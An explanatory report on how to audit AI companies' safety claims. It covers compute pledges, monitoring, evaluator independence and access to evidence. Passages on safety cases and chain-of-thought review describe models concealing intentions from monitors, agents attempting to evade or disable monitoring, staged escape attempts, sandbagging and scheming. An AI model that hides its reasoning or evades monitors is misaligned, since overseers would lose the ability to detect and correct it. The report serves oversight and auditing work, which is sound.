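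That summer, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment of 20% of "its computing resources" (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment on X on 1 August (Dataconomy, 2024), but its wording had changed by then.

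| Statement | Share of what? | Over what period? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Computing power secured by then | The next four years | Solving superintelligence alignment |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Multiple years | AI safety, across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts "across the entire company" |

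Leike's complaint could be accurate without proving that OpenAI broke its promise. The announcement tied the computing power to a problem that many teams would work on, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But it also introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, so Leike's staff had good reason to expect much of it. An auditor in May 2024 could have reported how much the team had received and compared this with what OpenAI had budgeted. To judge whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, the auditor would first have had to decide how much of the computing power the team was owed, and by when.

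#### Share of what?

Suppose a company had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 million chip-hours over four years (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). It then buys many more chips and uses 1 billion chip-hours in those four years. If it uses 20 million of them for alignment, a fifth of what it had secured at the start, it keeps the promise on the first reading, yet alignment gets only 2% of its computing power. A fifth of everything it used would be 200 million chip-hours.

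News reports can easily omit this distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described the pledge as at least 20% of the company's computing resources, which sounds like a fifth of all its computing power. The auditor would also need rules for whether "secured" includes chips ordered but not yet received, and for comparing old chips with new ones that do more work per hour.

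#### Over which period?

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. The last schedule might satisfy the wording of the commitment while giving the researchers very little when they needed it. An auditor could ask the company to publish a yearly schedule, then report whether the company met both the schedule and the final total.

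#### What counts as safety?

The 2023 pledge was about controlling systems much smarter than people. The 2024 wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", could also include filters for today's chatbots, tests for bias, and staff looking for misuse. Both kinds of work may be valuable, but moving computing power from alignment research to filters would reduce the amount counted under the 2023 wording but not under the 2024 wording.

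An audit's result can also depend on whether monitoring counts as safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded a system that watches its most capable models for dangerous behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. This is a different 20% from the one in the pledge, and OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing power those models use. If they used 30%, monitoring would take up about 6% of the total including monitoring. An auditor who counted that as safety work would find OpenAI nearly a third of the way to the target, even if it ran no alignment experiments.

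Some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, may make it safer and also easier to sell. The auditor could count all the computing power used for such work as safety spending, none of it, or only the extra that the safety part required. Any of these rules might be defensible, as long as the company publishes it before anyone adds up the totals.

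### How an auditor could check the figure

Suppose a company publishes a definition of safety research and reports that 20% of the computing power it used last year went to jobs that met the definition. Its records label every job "safety" or "other". The auditor wants to know how much of the computing power labelled "safety" really went to something else.

Checking every job would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample of 60 from the "safety" jobs. The sample is weighted by computing power, so a job that used 1,000 chip-hours is ten times as likely to be picked as one that used 100. The easiest way to do this is to pick chip-hours at random and look up the job each belongs to. Without the weighting, the sample might consist mostly of tiny experiments and miss one huge product run falsely labeled "safety".

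The auditor reads the code and results of all 60 and finds no false labels. This doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *q* of the labelled computing power were mislabelled, the chance of drawing 60 good jobs in a row would be (1 − *q*)^60. The auditor looks for the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^60 = 0.05

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

With 95% confidence, at most about 4.9% of the computing power labelled as safety research is mislabelled, so the true share for safety research is at least 20% × (1 − 0.049), or about 19%. A few errors in the sample, or a larger sample, would change this result.

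| Sample | False labels found | Upper bound on mislabelling | True share is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 jobs | 0 | 4.9% | 19.0% |
| 60 jobs | 3 | 12.4% | 17.5% |
| 300 jobs | 0 | 1.0% | 19.8% |

Sampling 300 jobs instead of 60 raises the lower limit by less than one percentage point, so the auditor would probably do better to spend the extra time checking the assumptions. The calculation assumes that the company reported its total computing power correctly. If the company left out a rented data centre and used 25% more than it reported, the lower limit falls from 19% to about 15%. The auditor can't detect this from the sample, because the missing jobs aren't in the records, but might detect it by comparing the records with electricity bills and chip invoices.

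The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false label, which takes some skill. An auditor who notices only half of the mislabelled jobs can be confident of only about 18%. The auditor also has to draw the sample personally from complete records, because the formula doesn't hold if the company chooses the 60 jobs.

After those checks, an auditor could give quite a strong opinion: "In our opinion, at least 19% of the computing power the company used last year went to safety research, as the company defines it." Few other public claims about safety work could be certified this precisely.

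The share of computing power spent on safety doesn't show whether the research helped, which matters most. A team could spend 19% of a company's computing power on badly designed experiments, or on running the same good experiment ten times, while another team might make an important discovery with 1%. The figure also doesn't show whether researchers got computing power when they needed it, because they might have received most of it in December after waiting all year. An auditor could learn more about that by listing the safety team's requests for chips, how many the company refused, and how it handled other teams' requests. Those records would have been a good test of Leike's complaint.

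OpenAI set a standard for success in 2023, when a footnote to its announcement said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This is a much better goal than a share of computing power, but it is only useful once the work is done. Halfway through, experts may disagree completely about whether a line of research is promising. AI models can't yet settle such disagreements. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, according to Kumari. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agree with one another.

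### Goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work. This version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the dropped pledge, an auditor could easily have checked from computing records whether training had stopped. Judging whether it should have stopped would have been very hard without a standard for "adequate" safeguards. The new condition also requires a judgement about what makes a lead significant. The Next Web notes that in August 2026 Anthropic argued it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. An auditor could test whether particular safeguards had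 held, but the conclusion that no pause was necessary would still be Anthropic's own judgement.

A dated goal can be easier to audit than a conditional pledge. Suppose such a roadmap included the goal "By October, our automated attack software will find more serious weaknesses in our models than outside researchers do." The auditor would have to settle much the same questions as for the 20% pledge. The software and the researchers must attack the same model for the same period, and someone must define a serious weakness and decide when two reports describe the same one.

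Suppose the software reports 120 weaknesses and the outside researchers report 80. The auditor finds that 70 of the software's reports are variations on one flaw, which leaves 51 separate weaknesses. If the researchers' 80 are all different, the company has missed its goal, even though its software reported 50% more weaknesses than they did.

The company could also meet the goal without improving anything, for instance by paying outside researchers less so that fewer of them take part. The auditor should report both totals, along with the number of researchers and what they earned. Even if the company met the goal honestly, the result would show only that the software had become better at finding weaknesses. It would not show whether the models had more or fewer weaknesses than before, because neither method counts the ones it misses.

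Anthropic can rewrite the roadmap, as it rewrote the pledge. Because a company can meet all its goals by replacing hard ones with easy ones, the auditor should also list every goal that Anthropic changed or removed during the year.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing training runs. In a safety case, the company has to show that a particular run can continue under its safeguards, so the auditor doesn't need to measure progress or compare the model with last year's.

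OpenAI's monitoring system illustrates what a safety case might contain. According to The Next Web, the system reads a model's step-by-step reasoning, watches its internal state, and alerts staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. The safety case could claim that if the model tried to break out of its test environment, staff would stop it before it did serious harm.

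The auditor could easily check whether staff finished the safety case before the run resumed. Testing the monitoring is harder but possible. Suppose the auditor stages 60 fake escape attempts at random times, and the system raises an alert within 30 minutes every time. By the same formula as before, the system probably misses no more than about 4.9% of attempts like these.

Catching fake attempts doesn't show that monitoring would catch a model that has learned to hide its plans, because such a model may behave nothing like the fakes. OpenAI's research found that monitoring a model's reasoning can lead it to conceal its intentions. Kumari reports that in October 2026, OpenAI described tests of its monitoring that included attempts by advanced AI agents to evade or disable it. These tests are better evidence than simple fakes, but they may not predict what a more capable model would do.

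Someone then has to decide whether the run is safe enough. Missing 4.9% of escape attempts might be acceptable if the worst result is a wasted day of computing, but would be reckless if a model could copy itself out of the company. The auditor can estimate the miss rate, but can't derive an acceptable rate from the evidence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that slowing down should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay. An auditor could certify that a company had met the bar only after a board, a regulator or the company itself had set it.

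A safety case for training also goes out of date unusually fast, because training changes the model. Evidence from the third week of a run might not apply in the sixth. Apollo Research accepts that auditing would fail if a model's abilities jumped so suddenly that it could fool every technique at once. To reduce that risk, the auditor could make its opinion expire after a set amount of further training, or as soon as the model passes a particular hacking test. The run would then need a new safety case.

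## Whether auditors can be independent of the company they check

An auditor who stages 60 escape attempts might find that a company's monitoring missed 20 of them. The auditor then has to report this to the company, which pays for the audit and hoped for a better result.

People who favour outside auditors doubt that an employee can be independent, because the company pays the employee's salary and controls their career. People who favour internal auditors reply that the company usually pays the outsider too. If it dislikes the outsider's report, it can let the contract run out without giving a reason, whereas it normally needs the board's agreement to dismiss a chief audit executive. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis,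 sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

Each side is right about the other's weakness. A more useful question is which arrangements make either kind of auditor report honestly. There is better evidence on this from aviation and pollution control than from AI.

### What protects internal auditors

The board's power to hire and fire the chief audit executive only partly protects that person's independence. The board should also set their pay, because a CEO who controlled the auditor's bonus could punish a critical report without firing anyone.

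Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors also can't audit work they did in the previous 12 months. If an engineer moved from the safety team to the audit unit at Tarnfield, the invented company from earlier, she would have to wait a year before auditing the bioweapons tests she used to run. By then, Tarnfield would have released three more models, and some of what she knew about the tests would be out of date. Auditors in AI therefore lose more useful knowledge while they wait than auditors in slower-moving industries do.

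These rules protect the head of the unit better than the staff. A junior auditor may hope for a better-paid job under one of the managers they audit. AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares. An auditor whose shares would lose value if a release were delayed has a reason to hope the tests were sound. The board could pay auditors only in cash, but it might then struggle to hire people with the right technical skills.

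### How management captures the function anyway

Schuett cites several studies of how hard it is for internal auditors to stay independent of senior management. One of them, Roussy's *Internal auditors' roles* (2013), drew on interviews with 42 internal auditors in Quebec's public sector. The auditors formally answered to audit committees but mostly saw themselves as helping and protecting the top manager.

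Managers also interfere more directly. Miller and Rittenberg surveyed almost 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). About 55% said someone had told them at least once to omit an important finding or change it significantly, and 49% said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. The survey doesn't show how many obeyed, and executives with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. Even so, attempts at interference seem to be common.

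A direct line to the board doesn't necessarily make internal auditors independent. In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), internal auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than to management, which led them to rate the risk lower when they reported to the committee. An auditor who takes bad news to the committee may embarrass a manager in front of the board, instead of discussing it with that manager privately.

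Control over the auditors' budget and careers seems to matter more. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) found that when audit committees had more say than management over internal auditors' reporting, budgets and dismissal, the auditors spent a larger share of their budget checking internal controls. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found poorer financial reporting at companies that rotated people through internal audit on their way to management jobs. Both studies found correlations, and well-run companies may have both stronger committees and better auditors. But the findings fit what the auditors in Quebec described.

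### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A government could try to protect a company's employees from their managers by having the employees answer to a regulator for part of their work. The United States has done this in aviation for decades, and the results at Boeing are unusually well documented.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new aircraft design meets its safety rules, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. The law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees examine test results and safety analyses and approve them on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them.

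Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing and dealt with them directly. In 2009, Boeing joined a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company choose and manage these employees. The FAA then mainly supervised Boeing's unit of roughly 1,500 members instead of each engineer. The FAA could also delegate more work as a project went on. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

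Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Several inquiries looked at the delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf. It also found that too few FAA specialists were involved and that they didn't know enough about MCAS. It recommended that Boeing's engineers be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

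The final report on the 737 MAX by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The staff also found that some delegated employees knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the FAA. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. In 2013, one delegated employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training.

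This evidence doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes. Boeing engineers misjudged how quickly pilots would react, and they might have done so without any pressure. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. Another argument for delegation is that FAA engineers would probably never know a Boeing aircraft as well as Boeing's own engineers do, though that knowledge was of little use to the FAA when Boeing's employees didn't share it.

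Congress kept the system and tried to protect the people in it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (2020) requires the FAA to approve each new member of the unit and assign its own advisers to the members. It also bars Boeing's supervisors from interfering with their work for the FAA. Boeing also changed how it managed the unit. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

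Boeing's delegated employees were closer to a safety team that signs off a model before release than to internal auditors. They approved designs themselves instead of checking how others had approved them, and they didn't report to the board. Unlike most internal auditors, they had a legal duty to an outside authority, but that duty didn't reliably outweigh the influence of the managers who controlled their pay. A government that let an AI company's safety staff certify models on its behalf would probably have the same problem.

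### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors have been at least as willing as internal ones to give the company the answer it wants. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced a system of environmental audits in 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

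The researchers and the regulator ran the trial for two years at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, they changed the auditors' terms:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could no longer withhold payment or offer more for a good result.
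3. Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same emissions again, without the auditor knowing in advance which readings they would check.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

The colleges also re-measured emissions at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would keep the factory out of trouble and still look like real measurements.

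Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked at both groups of factories during the trial and were more truthful where the new terms applied, so their honesty seems to have depended more on the terms than on their character.

Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator could punish serious violations, so accurate audit reports gave those factories a reason to clean up.

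This experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of internal auditors, because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random. It can't show which of the changes mattered most, since most of them were introduced together. If the re-checks caused nearly all of the effect, for example, who paid the auditors might not matter much.

An AI company is also harder to re-check than a chimney. Competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent and honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Re-checks would work best for narrower claims, such as the number of times a saved version of a model gave a harmful answer to a fixed set of questions.

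Random assignment would also be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier company. If a state had three qualified auditors on its register and one had just worked for the company, only two would be left to draw from. Even a draw between two would stop the company from picking the more lenient one. The state could assign the auditor for several years to give the auditor time to learn how the company works.

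### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

The first agreements to place evaluators inside AI companies have few of Gujarat's safeguards. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its evaluators would include the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

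Anthropic chose the evaluator, Accenture, and will pay it directly. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms use Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If an evaluator at Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would make work harder for consultants elsewhere in Accenture who build client projects on it. Anthropic's reason for choosing Accenture, the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice, comes from the same relationship. No public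 evidence shows that the relationship has affected an evaluation, but the work has barely begun.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter set three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
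- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. Nothing published suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings, but a firm with a fixed fee for one contract can still worry about losing a much larger one.

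The letter also asked companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control and to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. By October, it had more than 200 signatories, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Many signatories work as evaluators and would benefit from rules that kept out large consulting firms. That interest is a reason to examine the letter's conditions carefully, but accounting has similar restrictions on auditors who sell other services to the companies they audit.

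### METR's refusal of payment

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Its OpenAI inquiry was unpaid, in line with its standard policy, according to a passage reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. METR also reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, though Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

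An auditor that refuses payment from a company can still have reasons to please it. METR said in its OpenAI report that it wants companies to invite it back. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks many of METR's staff might have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

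The criticism of METR's authority is the strongest part of this argument. Social ties are harder to avoid, because the people who understand these models well have mostly worked or studied together, but an evaluator could keep staff away from companies where they have close friends or former partners and still send someone competent. However, only a law or a long contract could give an evaluator a right to stay that the company can't take away.

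Anthropic's agreement with METR in October gave METR some independence. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

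CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker publication rights. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic can choose and remove them, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

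OpenAI kept more control over who assesses it when it signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. A company may have good security reasons to vet individuals, but if it can reject someone without explaining why, it could also keep out the evaluator who was most critical of it last time. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, did obtain a useful protection. Under terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

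Several people have proposed something closer to Gujarat's central pool. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would both select and pay the assessors. The fund would need to do both, because assessors chosen by the companies would still have reason to keep them happy, even if the money came from a pool. Somebody would also have to put enough money into the fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem, "as always, is money".

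### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a fully independent auditor depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal had reported the dismissals first, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also helped investigate the attack.

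Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

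Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it.

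OpenAI rejects their explanation. Its statement of 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

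Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential information, and an employee who works with outsiders can share too much. But an employer looking for a pretext could make the same statement. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI chose METR as one of four assessors in November.

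The dismissals could still make audits worse. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is telling the truth. If people don't know what their colleagues did wrong, it is safest to tell an auditor as little as possible.

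A manager would find it harder to call it a leak when an employee gives a confidential document to an internal auditor than to an outside one. For outside auditors, the company could put in writing what staff may share and with whom. The audit committee could also review, before it took effect, the dismissal of anyone who had helped an auditor in the past year. If the committee had reviewed OpenAI's evidence against Korbak, his colleagues would have known that someone other than his managers had seen it, even if the public had not.

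### Safeguards that internal auditors could borrow

The evidence is strongest for the combination of changes in Gujarat, and a company could copy parts of it for its own auditors.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Version for internal auditors |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't choose the auditor | Gujarat, as part of a package | The board appoints the head of the unit, and an outsider picks some of the audits at random |
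| The people under audit don't control pay | Gujarat's central pool; managers' remaining influence over pay at Boeing | The audit committee sets pay for the whole unit, in cash |
| Someone re-checks the auditor's work | Gujarat, as part of a package | Outsiders repeat a random sample of audits every year |
| Auditors can talk freely to an outside authority | Boeing inquiries recommended it, but nobody has tested it well | Auditors may contact a regulator without permission, and managers may not punish them for it |
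| The auditor has nothing else to gain from the company | Studies of internal auditors who later become managers | Auditors can't take a job under a manager they audited for two years |

The re-checks would probably add the most, because they don't rely on the auditor's good intentions. The IIA already requires an outside assessment of each internal audit function, but only once every five years. An AI company could release more than a dozen major models in that time.

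A yearly re-check could be fairly small. In the earlier example, where Tarnfield's internal auditors wrongly passed six of 60 tests, an outsider who repeated 12 at random would catch at least one false pass about three-quarters of the time. The internal auditors wouldn't know which 12 the outsider would choose. If the chief audit executive could lose their job over a false pass, those odds might be enough to make the unit resist the manager.

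A fixed salary from the audit committee is cheaper and easier to arrange, but managers could still influence auditors by excluding them from meetings or answering their questions slowly. The auditors should record every such delay and every request to change a finding, and give the committee this list with their report. In the survey by Miller and Rittenberg, about half of the chief audit executives had experienced at least one such incident.

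## What auditors must be allowed to see

Even an auditor whom no manager can fire depends on the company for evidence. Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. AI companies have an unusual reason to refuse, because some of what an auditor might ask for would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone who read the full results of a bioweapons test, for instance, might learn which of the model's answers were correct.

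Gomez and colleagues argue that a company can share some information with auditors at little risk and put extra protection around the rest.

### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, a classification Homewood and colleagues had proposed for outside compliance reviews.

Structural information describes how a company means to run its safety work, and includes the organisation chart, the safety team's charter and the board minutes that mention the team's work. An auditor can use these to find out whether the head of safety answers to the person who wants the next release, and whether the safety framework has ever stopped or changed a release. Without them, the auditor doesn't know who is accountable for what and can't plan the audit properly. A leak would mostly embarrass the company, so Gomez and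 colleagues see structural information as the clearest case for unrestricted access.

Procedural information includes the written method for a bioweapons test and the instructions for handling an incident. An auditor who has the test method can judge whether the test, if staff carried it out as written, would detect a model's ability to help create bioweapons, instead of knowing only that the company intends to test for it. Sharing procedural information carries a moderate security risk, because someone who knows which signs a monitoring system looks for can try to avoid them.

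The auditor needs operational information to learn whether people follow the method. This comes from interviews, incident records, internal messages and watching staff at work. In an interview, for example, a tester might explain that she had two days for a test that should take two weeks. Without such evidence, an auditor can confirm that a control is well designed but not that it works. Operational information is also more sensitive than the written procedures, because it can reveal how staff get around controls when they are in a hurry.

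Technical information includes model weights, system logs, training code and raw test results. It lets the auditor check the work directly. For example, if a red team found a way past a model's safeguards, the auditor could read the raw logs to see whether the repair fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts the red team tried. Without technical information, an auditor can say almost nothing about the model, and much less about the systems around it than they could with it. Technical information is also the most dangerous kind to share, although a table of test scores is much less useful to a thief than the weights.

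### How an opinion weakens as access shrinks

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented company from earlier, has software that watches every AI agent working inside the company. When the software raises an alert, someone on the safety team must review it within an hour.

An auditor with all four kinds of information picks 200 agent sessions at random from the records of Tarnfield's computing cluster and looks for each one in the monitoring logs. The logs contain 194 of them. The other six ran through an old tool that nobody had connected to the monitoring software. Staff reviewed every alert from the 194 on time. The table shows how the auditor's opinion changes as Tarnfield withdraws access to this information, starting with the most sensitive kind.

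| What the auditor can see | The strongest opinion the evidence supports | What the auditor could now miss |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | The software covered 194 of 200 sampled sessions, and staff reviewed every alert from them on time | Bad behaviour that the software doesn't recognise and nobody thought to test |
| Structural, procedural and operational | According to staff and incident records, the team reviews alerts on time | The six sessions that the software never saw |
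| Structural and procedural | The procedure would work if staff followed it | Staff who close alerts without reading them |
| Structural only | The company has a monitoring policy, and a named manager is responsible for it | A procedure that exempts the most capable agents |

Tarnfield could truthfully announce after any of these audits that an auditor had reviewed its monitoring. An engineer might mention the old tool in an interview, but only if she knew about it and thought it mattered. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors who can't get technical access give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

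### Reviews based on documents and answers

Outsiders have reviewed safety work at AI companies with different amounts of access. METR had relatively little when it reviewed OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain the model to reach the "High" level of danger for biology or cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, so its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

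OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated these experiments, so the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The assessors sent recommendations over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its retraining process in response. It published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

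Gomez and colleagues describe METR's review as based on procedural documents alone. OpenAI's account mentions sharing records of test runs, which suggests that the assessors had somewhat more. METR didn't test the model itself for this review, so it could judge whether OpenAI's method was a sensible way to look for the worst case, but not whether OpenAI had found it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the contribution "input" to OpenAI's risk assessment.

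METR had more operational information when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, because Anthropic gave interviews as well as written answers. METR then rated the evidence for Anthropic's claims as strong in some places and limited in others. These ratings are more useful than a single verdict because they show which parts of the argument rest mainly on Anthropic's word.

Anthropic's own stress-testing team reviewed the same report. Its members worked at the company, so Anthropic could show them sensitive evidence without sharing it outside. Having both reviews was sensible because METR was more independent and the stress-testers were better able to check the evidence behind the written answers. To learn how much access matters, a company could ask both kinds of reviewer to rate the same claims and then study each disagreement.

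Written answers can be useful even when an auditor can't verify them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its test results for GPT-5 weren't misleading. A company can easily leave an awkward fact out of a report, but if an auditor knows to ask about it directly, the company would have to lie to hide it.

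### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. AI companies often hide the raw text from users, but it can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI says some cases of sandbagging or scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions) might be detectable only by reading the chain of thought.

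Apollo Research could read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for a study of scheming, but only for a set period and at a limited rate. These limits make it harder to extract large amounts of sensitive material, but they may also make rare behaviour harder to find. If a model schemed in one task out of 1,000, an evaluator who read its reasoning on 500 tasks would have about a 61% chance of seeing no scheming. Reading 3,000 would reduce that to about 5%. A company that sets a limit should therefore ask the evaluator how rare a behaviour the study needs to detect.

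Companies have since shared raw reasoning more widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The pilot was broader than a test of one model before its release, which matters because a company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before any customer does.

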